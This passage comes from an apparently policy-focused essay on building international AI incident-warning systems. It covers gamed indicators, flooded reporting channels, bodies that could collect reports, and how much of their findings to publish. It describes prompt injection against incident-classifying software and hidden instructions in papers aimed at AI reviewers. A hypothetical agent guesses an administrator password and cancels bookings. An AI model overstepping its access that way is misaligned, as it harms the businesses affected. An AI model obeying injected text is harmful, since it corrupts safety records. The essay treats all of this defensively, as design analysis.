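The first case came in October 2017, when the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with member countries. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78 did not reflect its reforms. The new draft ranked China 85th, because similar countries had improved more.

- **16 October:** The team approved the final report, with China at 85.
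- **17 October:** Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data added.
- **18 October:** The team found that this would lift China to 70. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons and asked what would happen if the team used only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results.
- **19 October:** The team found that this would raise other countries' ranks too. Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and a founder of the report, then worked with its managers to find other changes. They altered three data points, and China rose to 78.
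- **31 October:** The Bank published the report.

The managers looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to other data. For example, they gave China more credit for a law on secured lending, about which experts disagreed. The three changes added nearly one point to China's score and raised its rank by seven places. Each could have passed for an ordinary judgement, so readers of the published figures were unlikely to notice.

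In the second case, Jordan was due to top the 2020 edition's list of most improved countries. Djankov told the team to find a way to move it down, and sent someone to check Jordan's reforms. When the data turned out to be correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score above Jordan's instead. Saudi Arabia had large advisory contracts with the Bank. Djankov also had the team leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan, whose government he distrusted.

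Staff knew the changes were improper but felt they could not safely report them to anyone. Djankov had said at a meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Some employees on short contracts feared that they would have to leave the United States if they lost their jobs. The team also had few written rules, so an employee who objected could not cite a rule that a manager was breaking.

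Georgieva denied asking Djankov to step in, and Djankov denied revising the 2018 report. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes and did not accuse any government official of misconduct. In October 2021 the board of the International Monetary Fund, which Georgieva now led, said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The World Bank had discontinued *Doing Business* the month before.

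Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits, access to the underlying data for researchers, and a rule that nobody outside the team should see the rankings before they were final. The last rule is easy to adopt and would have helped a great deal, because people can't lobby against a rank of 85 before publication if they don't know about it.

Money can distort figures more directly when the people who supply them profit from the result. LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, set the interest on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of banks estimated the interest rate they would pay to borrow from one another. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. Traders who stood to profit from the rate asked colleagues to adjust the estimates in their favor, and during the financial crisis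 some banks understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about $450 million, and penalties for other banks followed.

Dropping the extreme estimates gave only partial protection. Suppose 16 banks submitted 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The administrator would drop the four highest and four lowest, and the remaining eight would average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submitted 3.00% instead, the administrator would drop its estimate, but the 3.04% estimate would now be included and the average would fall to 3.075%. On contracts worth $10 billion, that difference of 0.01 percentage points comes to $250,000 over three months.

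An AI warning system could calculate incident rates from logs instead of asking developers for estimates, much as most new dollar contracts now use an interest rate based on actual overnight loans. Someone would still have to check that the logs were complete.

### Flooding the channel

Someone can keep a warning system from finding genuine reports by submitting many false ones. Suppose an office receives 10 genuine reports a day and can check 20. If someone adds 190 false reports that look just as plausible, the 20 that staff check will include one genuine report on average.

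In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for the repeal that produced 8.5 million of them. A college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million, using software and invented names.

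A small number of fake votes can change a ranking when scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites research showing that a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, could change the top ranks on Chatbot Arena. Account checks and limits on how fast people can vote make this harder.

A reporting system can be flooded with false reports even when nobody is attacking it, as happened to the curl software project. Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to *The pressure*, a post by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, on daniel.haxx.se. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws. It confirmed 87 reports and paid out more than $100,000. Then people began to send in reports that AI had written and nobody had checked. The share of reports that proved real fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, and each false one took time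 to disprove.

According to LWN, Stenberg tried a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning users, who could open a new account the next day, and public shaming, which helped a little. The project then ended the payments on 31 January 2026, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out any reward.

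Payments may not explain why the flood of worthless reports began or ended. Reports did fall at first after the payments stopped, but other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise. When someone asked why quality had improved so suddenly in March, Stenberg replied under the username bagder that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the worthless reports have been practically gone since the spring.

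By the middle of the year, accurate but long AI-assisted reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. On 26 October the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers could help, though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Stenberg reported in his *Daniel's week* message of 14 November 2026 that one AI scan by Anthropic had delivered 45 findings at once. At the time, the team considered five of them real vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. In his 5 December message, he wrote that another 25 had arrived and would have to wait until after the next release.

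True reports can overwhelm a reporting channel as well as false ones, and filtering out the false reports will not reduce the number of true ones. Companies that report everything because they fear fines create a similar problem. An AI incident office would need a way to put the most serious reports first, and staff to read the rest.

Open reporting systems also let people file false reports and misuse honest ones. Anyone can report a suspected side effect to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and the public can search the reports. A doctor tested the system by claiming that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and officials removed it only after contacting him and getting his consent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners did more damage by presenting the number of deaths reported after vaccination as the number of deaths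 caused by vaccines. When a country vaccinates hundreds of millions of people, many will die of other causes soon afterwards.

Closing a public reporting system because people misuse its data would be a mistake. In 1999, 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants led US officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, and further study confirmed the danger. A public AI record will face the same misuse, especially from rivals who quote raw totals. Labels that separate allegations from confirmed cases, along with usage figures, make a misleading total easier to rebut but will not stop people from quoting it.

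### Misleading the software that reads the news

Some databases rely on software to find and classify incidents. An attacker could try to manipulate the software with a false story, or with text that it wrongly processes as an instruction.

False reports and hidden instructions to AI systems have both been documented in other settings. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped by about 1% and recovered within minutes, and many observers blamed trading programs that reacted to the words. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden text that told AI reviewers to be positive. This finding shows that people attempt such attacks, but not that the papers got better reviews. Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests suggest that some attempts would work.

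Nobody appears to have documented an attack of this kind on an AI incident database, so the following examples are conjecture. A company might plant accounts that play down its own failure, or serious accusations against a competitor. The first tactic might work on the OECD monitor, which takes a vote among articles, because copies of a single press release could outvote one careful investigation. An attacker who wanted to hide an incident might find it easier to add confusing coverage than to remove the original story.

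The software should count independent original sources instead of articles, and it should only be able to choose from a fixed set of labels. Restricting it to labels limits the harm from a hidden instruction, but the instruction could still make it choose the wrong label. A person should therefore read the original sources before any serious alarm goes out, which could take hours. For a weekly trend, checking a sample is probably enough.

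### What the defences cost

Most defences give up something else that a warning system needs.

| Defence | Most useful against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Hidden or misclassified events | Skilled staff, and access to confidential logs |
| Comparison with independent sources | False figures | Delay, and many harms have no second source |
| Secret or changing tests | Training for the test | Outsiders can't check the test, and trends break |
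| Identified reporters | Floods of false reports | Anonymity |
| Separating compilers from funders and managers | Pressure on staff | A secure source of other money |

Random audits are the best general defence, because a company can't predict which events auditors will check. Suppose a company misclassified 20 of its 200 events. An auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the company had misclassified only two, the chance would fall to about 28%. Audits are therefore much better at detecting repeated misreporting than a single hidden disaster, for which whistleblowers and victims matter more.

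Keeping test questions secret makes a test harder to game, but it also hides the test's mistakes, and outsiders have to trust that the questions measure something real. One compromise is to publish the method in advance and the questions after retiring them. Whenever the questions change, testers should run the old and new sets on the same models for a while, so that people can tell whether better scores come from safer models or an easier test.

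Requiring reporters to give their names would stop much of the flooding but would also deter employees, who have the most to lose. An AI reporting office could avoid part of this conflict as NASA does, by confirming that someone works at a company without keeping their name. It could also accept fully anonymous reports and act on them only when other evidence supported them.

Evaluators have difficulty finding funding that is independent of developers. Developers have the money and the technical knowledge, so many evaluators sell them services. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be safer than voluntary fees, because a company could not withdraw its share after a bad result. But a levy would not have protected the *Doing Business* team, who were pressured by their own managers and needed written rules and a safe place to complain.

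### Why rankings attract more gaming

A ranking can turn a trivial difference into a large reward. Suppose two companies compete for a $50 million government contract, which goes to the one whose model scores higher on a safety test. The models are equally good, but the gap between their scores varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one company games the test and gains half a point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 69%, which adds about $9.6 million to the amount it can expect to receive on average. If the government instead paid each company $1 million per point, the same half-point would bring in $500,000.

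The temptation to manipulate a ranking is greatest when competitors are close together. Hays and colleagues note that the top model on Arena beat the one in 20th place in only 58% of votes. They also argue that companies have more reason to manipulate such rankings as buyers and investors come to rely on them. Because ranks are relative, a country or company can fall while improving, as China did in the 2017 draft, which creates a grievance that an unranked record would not.

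Records can be gamed even if they do not rank anyone. Banks distorted LIBOR, which had no ranking, because money depended on it. Rankings can do some good, since a developer that wants a higher rank may make its models safer. The case against rankings is strongest where the scores are too imprecise to support the order and a buyer or regulator acts on the order anyway.

Instead of being ranked, models could be grouped into broad bands. Xu and colleagues found 13 of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified too close to separate from the leaders, so a single top band would describe the evidence better than 13 ranks. The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, first published in 2024, gives scores by topic and no overall ranking. But if a contract or an inspection depends on a model's band, a developer just on the wrong side of a boundary will have the same temptation as the company that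 lost $1.03 million.

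## Who would run a global system and what it would publish

Most defences against gaming need an organisation that can inspect logs, keep secrets and publish findings that a company or government would rather hide. No organisation does all of this for AI worldwide. Several international bodies study AI risk or test models together, but outside the European Union none of them can make a company report a failure. None is responsible for warning other countries about failures.

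### What one country can see

The UN's scientific panel on AI points out in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A rough calculation shows how much pooling reports could help. Suppose a fault causes 12 incidents, each equally likely to happen in any of 24 countries, and analysts recognise the fault once they have seen three cases. The chance that at least one country sees three on its own is about 27%. If seven countries pool their reports, the chance that they see three between them rises to about 73%, and if all 24 do, they are certain to. These figures assume that somebody reports every incident, so a real system would do worse.

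The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and credited seven with relatively stable arrangements for warning each other. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme.

| Arrangement | Countries with a relatively stable version, out of 24 |
|---|---|
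| Monitoring signals of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test methods | 14 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies | 6 |

At least ten countries therefore monitor signals of risk without a stable way to collect incident reports. For one country to notify another, both countries also need a notification arrangement. Only seven of the 24 countries have one, so both countries have one in just 21 of the 276 possible pairs, or about 8%.

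The true position is probably worse, because only three of the 24 countries are in the World Bank's two lowest income groups, and the assessment counts arrangements, not reports that crossed a border. It also combines incident reporting and near misses in one indicator, so some of the six countries may not cover near misses. None of the AI laws described earlier requires companies to report near misses in general.

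### What each design could do

A body's usefulness for warning depends more on what it can demand, what it can see and what action it can trigger than on its name.

| Design | Could demand | Would see | Could trigger | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI observatory | Nothing, unless national laws help | Incident reports and a registry of major systems | Advice and an annual report | Only proposed |
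| UN scientific panel | Nothing | Research and companies' disclosures | Debate among governments | Exists |
| OECD reporting body | Nothing from companies | News, and whatever governments share | Nothing directly | News monitor and common report format exist |
| UN agency with powers of verification | Whatever a treaty allowed | Possibly the inside of companies | A meeting of states when a model crosses a threshold | Only proposed |
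| Network of national AI institutes | Nothing as a network | Test results, some on unreleased models | Joint tests | Exists, mainly for testing |
| Industry centre | Whatever members agree to | Members' own failures | Repairs and peer pressure | Some voluntary sharing; peer inspection only proposed |
| Weekly US risk council | Attendance by invitation | Companies' findings and intelligence | Government tests or an emergency response | Only proposed |
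| US threat fusion centre | Voluntary reports | Classified threats and companies' findings | Warnings to agencies and companies | Only proposed |

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023), published by the Carnegie Council, proposes the broadest of these designs. The observatory would keep a standard incident database and a registry of the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. The registry would be very useful to a warning system because it would supply the exposure figures that incident counts lack and show whom to contact when a system fails. But the observatory would leave rules to governments, and companies have good reasons to withhold usage data, so the registry would probably have little data without national laws requiring companies to report.

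Mulgan and colleagues took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model but wanted something far faster. The climate panel has completed six assessments since 1988. The UN's AI panel, which has 40 members, published its brief on the Hugging Face breach 67 days after the breach became public, which is quick for a scientific body but much too slow for an alarm. The brief drew on disclosures by the two companies and on METR's investigation, so the panel depended on what OpenAI had let others see. The brief sets out options instead of recommendations. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel adds that it does not predict a severe loss of control, and that uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

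The OECD already has a common format for incident reports, which countries can adapt to their own rules. This would make reports from different places much easier to match. The national institutes have technical skill that the OECD lacks. Their group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has tested AI agents jointly. Some members can examine models before release, but their individual agreements with developers don't automatically let them share their findings with the others.

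An industry centre could gather more information without waiting for a law. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the example of American nuclear companies, which founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute's inspectors grade each plant in confidence, and a good grade can lower its insurance premiums. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they founded the institute, so rivals could not use a frank report to take their customers. A government regulator also oversaw them. AI developers compete for the same customers, and in most places no regulator would step in if the centre failed.

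Two American proposals would bring in intelligence agencies. In one, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA until 2025, argues for a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. After each meeting, the council would send one senior White House official a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation for recent signals. That official could order tests or convene an emergency response. Giving one person this authority is the best part of the proposal, and most of the international designs don't do it. Easterly says the council needs no new statute, but without one a company could refuse to take part.

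*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, starting with biological risks. Companies would report suspicious users and dangerous capabilities, and the government would share classified intelligence in return. Firewalls would stop officials from using the reports to punish companies. Hersman thinks a fully joint international centre would be too complex and slow to negotiate, so allies would connect their own centres. This might work well for the United States and its closest partners, but it would offer little to the many countries that have neither frontier developers nor access to classified American intelligence.

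In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) conclude that no single institution can lead on assessing AI's risks. The same seems true of warning about them. National offices can have the legal power to demand logs, and a small shared desk can compare their findings, using the OECD's format and the institutes' testers. The UN panel can study the results later. This arrangement doesn't require a single global authority, which governments have so far failed to agree on.

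### What governments have promised

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration on controlling frontier AI. dpa-AFX reported that 22 countries had adopted it, while Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

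The leaders' call for oversight is not binding, and they created no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The organisers differ over which body should do the work. enikos.gr reports that Finland's president would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but wants to leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it involves the UN. Norway's prime minister hoped the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 would take it up.

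Britain has since proposed the Manchester Compact, which has four parts, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use for good. Under the part on openness, developers would be expected to report incidents quickly, but nobody has yet specified which incidents it would cover or who would receive the reports. Britain hopes that G20 members will sign in November 2027, so the compact cannot help before then. The United States belongs to the G20, but President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

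In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate body backed by China. A statement from a concurrent conference called for early warning and international crisis management, but the agreement does not by itself create a reporting channel. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

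### Public or confidential?

Any of these bodies would have to decide who may read its warnings. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports that scientists from 31 countries are asking for a public international register of cases in which AI systems escape containment. One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, compares the proposal to independent investigations of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns.

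Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. The researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on a German wiki released their data for that reason. Publication also supports trust, because when a government never publishes bad news about its own companies, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding bad news or has none. It matters most to countries without a testing institute, where a ministry may have no technical evidence about a model except what other governments publish.

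There are also serious reasons to restrict what the system publishes. An account of how an agent escaped from a test could help someone else's agent escape. Usage figures can reveal trade secrets, and a report based on intelligence can expose its source. Much of what a company loses by reporting a failure comes from publicity, so companies would report fewer failures if the system published everything immediately. Hersman adds that a company could face penalties under export-control law for passing on a finding about weapons, which makes it safer to stay silent. A secure channel with clear legal authority would reduce that risk, while a public register would increase it.

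The argument about candour is strongest for near misses inside a company, which outsiders would otherwise never discover, and much weaker for a break-in at another company, where the victim already knows something happened.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among ways to make AI more secure. The experts meant sharing through dedicated, trusted systems that connect companies and governments. Their ranking supports building such a system, but it doesn't settle how much of the shared information the public should see.

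### How finance ministers hear bad news

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, have run a confidential early warning exercise since 2009. The G20 had asked for one in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Twice a year, the two organisations brief finance ministers and central bank governors in a closed session. The briefings focus on unlikely events that would do great damage, and include suggestions for what governments could do about them. The IMF leads on the economy and the Board on regulation.

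Confidentiality suits this exercise because a public warning can set off a financial crisis. Warnings about AI rarely cause the harm they describe. Telling people that an agent deletes files doesn't make it delete more, although telling attackers about an unrepaired weakness might help them exploit it. The need for secrecy therefore usually ends when somebody repairs the fault, whereas doubts about a bank can last for years.

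The exercise has two other features worth copying. Its participants can act because they control budgets and regulators, and IMF members have a treaty obligation to supply economic data. Without similar powers, a confidential AI briefing would contain only what companies chose to mention. Meeting every six months would be far too slow to deal with a faulty AI agent, but it could suit slower dangers such as the spread of biological skills to open-weight models.

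The main drawback of giving warnings to ministers in a closed session is that outsiders can't check the warnings' accuracy. Researchers could count the false alarms and missed crises of other financial models because the methods and data were public.

### The US centre that stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, but testing continued, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White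 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw the halt as a bid by the national cyber director for more control, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role.

Members of Congress were asking about the pause in August, and the centre was still not publishing in November. That month, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had a new name, no permanent director and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought a closer link to the president might bring it more money and attention.

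The government still made some information public. In July NIST, the centre's parent institute, announced a separate platform for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October federal agencies published their voluntary practices for control incidents. Neither replaces an assessment of what a particular new model can do.

Nothing public shows that the halt made companies more candid. All five developers had agreed to early access while the centre was still publishing, so publication had evidently not driven them away. They may have expected the centre to keep the most sensitive results private, as Britain's institute does with its most dangerous tasks. The halt can't be blamed for everything that followed, since the centre was also losing staff and leaders. Still, the case is a warning that a restriction officials describe as temporary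 can easily become permanent if it has no end date and nobody has to justify renewing it.

### Three levels of publication

A warning system can avoid much of this dispute by releasing different information at different times. Intelligence agencies already do this, as Hersman notes, by writing a less secret version of a report for wider use and lowering its classification over time. For AI incidents, the levels might be:

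| Level | When | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted alert | Within a day of a credible report | The developer, hosting companies, likely victims and one office in each country | The affected version, the danger, the confidence, what to do and an expiry date |
| Anonymised record | After 90 days, or sooner if the fault is repaired | Everyone | What happened, the cause, the repair and whether recipients acted |
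| Public totals | Every three months | Everyone | Incidents by type, amount of use, who takes part and an estimate of what is missing |

The 90-day limit should be firm, with one extension if an independent reviewer agrees that publication would still be dangerous. Anonymity will be imperfect because there are so few frontier developers, but it can still protect victims and employees. It also helps companies, since readers guessing a company's identity does it less damage than an official announcement.

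The last column, which lists the gaps in reporting, matters most for the public totals. Without it, readers can't tell whether a country's count of zero reflects a thorough audit or the lack of a reporting office.

### One fault in two countries

Suppose a shipping company in Norway uses an AI agent to collect customs papers. The website of a port operator in Ghana rejects the agent's login. The agent guesses an administrator's password, gets in and cancels 40 bookings while it looks for the papers. The port's staff notice the cancellations, but they don't know that an AI agent was responsible.

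1. At noon, the port sends its server logs to Ghana's contact office, without having to prove that AI was involved. The office forwards them to the shared desk.
2. By evening, the desk has traced the traffic to a cloud company, which identifies its customer in Norway. Norway's contact office uses its legal powers to obtain the agent's logs.
3. On Tuesday morning, the logs reveal the model and version. The desk searches its files and finds similar reports from Chile and Japan, where nobody had identified the model. It sends a restricted alert telling hosts to block the agent from administrator pages for 14 days.
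4. The following Monday, the developer releases a repair and the desk cancels the alert.
5. Within 90 days, the desk publishes a record of the fault, the three incidents and the repair, without names.
6. At the end of the quarter, the desk publishes totals. Developers that supplied usage figures had 12 incidents of unauthorised access in 240 million agent sessions, or 0.05 per million. Audits suggest that only a third of such incidents reach the desk, so the true rate is probably nearer 0.15. The desk also lists two large developers that supplied no figures.

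On their own, Ghana would have seen one hacked website and Norway would probably have seen nothing. Ghana also gets an explanation within a day, even though it has no AI institute.

The weakest point is Monday evening, because a company may not be allowed to identify a customer to a foreign body, and formal requests for legal help between governments can take months. The countries would have to agree in advance on a fast route, for example by letting the cloud company tell only the office in the customer's country. Otherwise, the alert might go out long after the bookings were relevant.

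### States that stay outside

If Norway had refused to join, the desk would still have had the logs from Ghana, Chile and Japan. It could have warned other ports and given them the addresses to block, but it might never have learned which model was at fault.

Trade gives the members some influence over outsiders. The EU already applies its reporting duties to foreign developers that offer their models in its market, regardless of their governments' views on international oversight. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* suggests learning from bodies that governments created quickly for one task, such as the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are more cautious about business from those countries. Neither method would reach a developer that sells nothing to the members.

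Fear of misunderstanding may be a better reason for rivals to join. In 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad. Within months, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention requiring states to notify others of accidents that could affect them. A *Foreign Policy* article, as summarised by Mehr News, proposes a similar channel for AI. In its example, an agent running in a Gulf data centre attacks a French company. France would have to decide quickly whether it faced criminals, an escaped test or a foreign intelligence service, and a wrong guess could lead to sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. A short message from the other government could prevent that, even if the two shared nothing else.

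Members should also send urgent alerts to non-member countries, since a fault that spreads abroad can spread back to members. They could still give countries a reason to join by reserving the underlying files and technical help for those that contribute reports.

### Models that nobody operates

If the shipping company had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no hosting company could have blocked the agent for everyone. The developer could release a repaired version, but it wouldn't know who still used the old one. Websites that distribute the model could attach a warning or withdraw the faulty version, which would slow its spread without removing existing copies.

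Restricted alerts work badly for open-weight models because nobody has a list of the people who need them. The desk would have to warn likely victims first, give them a few days to strengthen their defences, and then tell the public well before 90 days had passed. Attackers would learn about the weakness too, but anyone with the model can already search it for weaknesses, so secrecy protects less than it does for a closed model.

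### Warnings without anyone to act

The Valencia flood showed what can happen when the official responsible for a warning hesitates. An international system may not even have such an official. The UN Security Council has discussed AI, but IPS Journal reports that many members didn't want the Council's work to intrude on other UN agencies.

Authority also causes trouble when there is no agreed evidence. On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a method of defeating their safeguards that the company considered narrow. The government let Anthropic restore them on 30 June. Hersman describes the two sides as inventing the rules as they went. Eighteen days is a long time to keep a product off the market without a shared account of the facts, whoever was right about the danger.

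A country that joins the system should therefore name an office that can at least demand logs and order a short suspension of one permission, such as an agent's ability to delete files. The office should have to answer each alert within a fixed time, even if only to say that it will do nothing. If it doesn't answer, the desk could send the alert to a minister and, after a further week, publish enough for people to protect themselves. Security researchers already use a similar deadline when a software company ignores a flaw. The deadline would keep a warning from being dropped because one office failed to reply, though it would not give the desk any power over a model.
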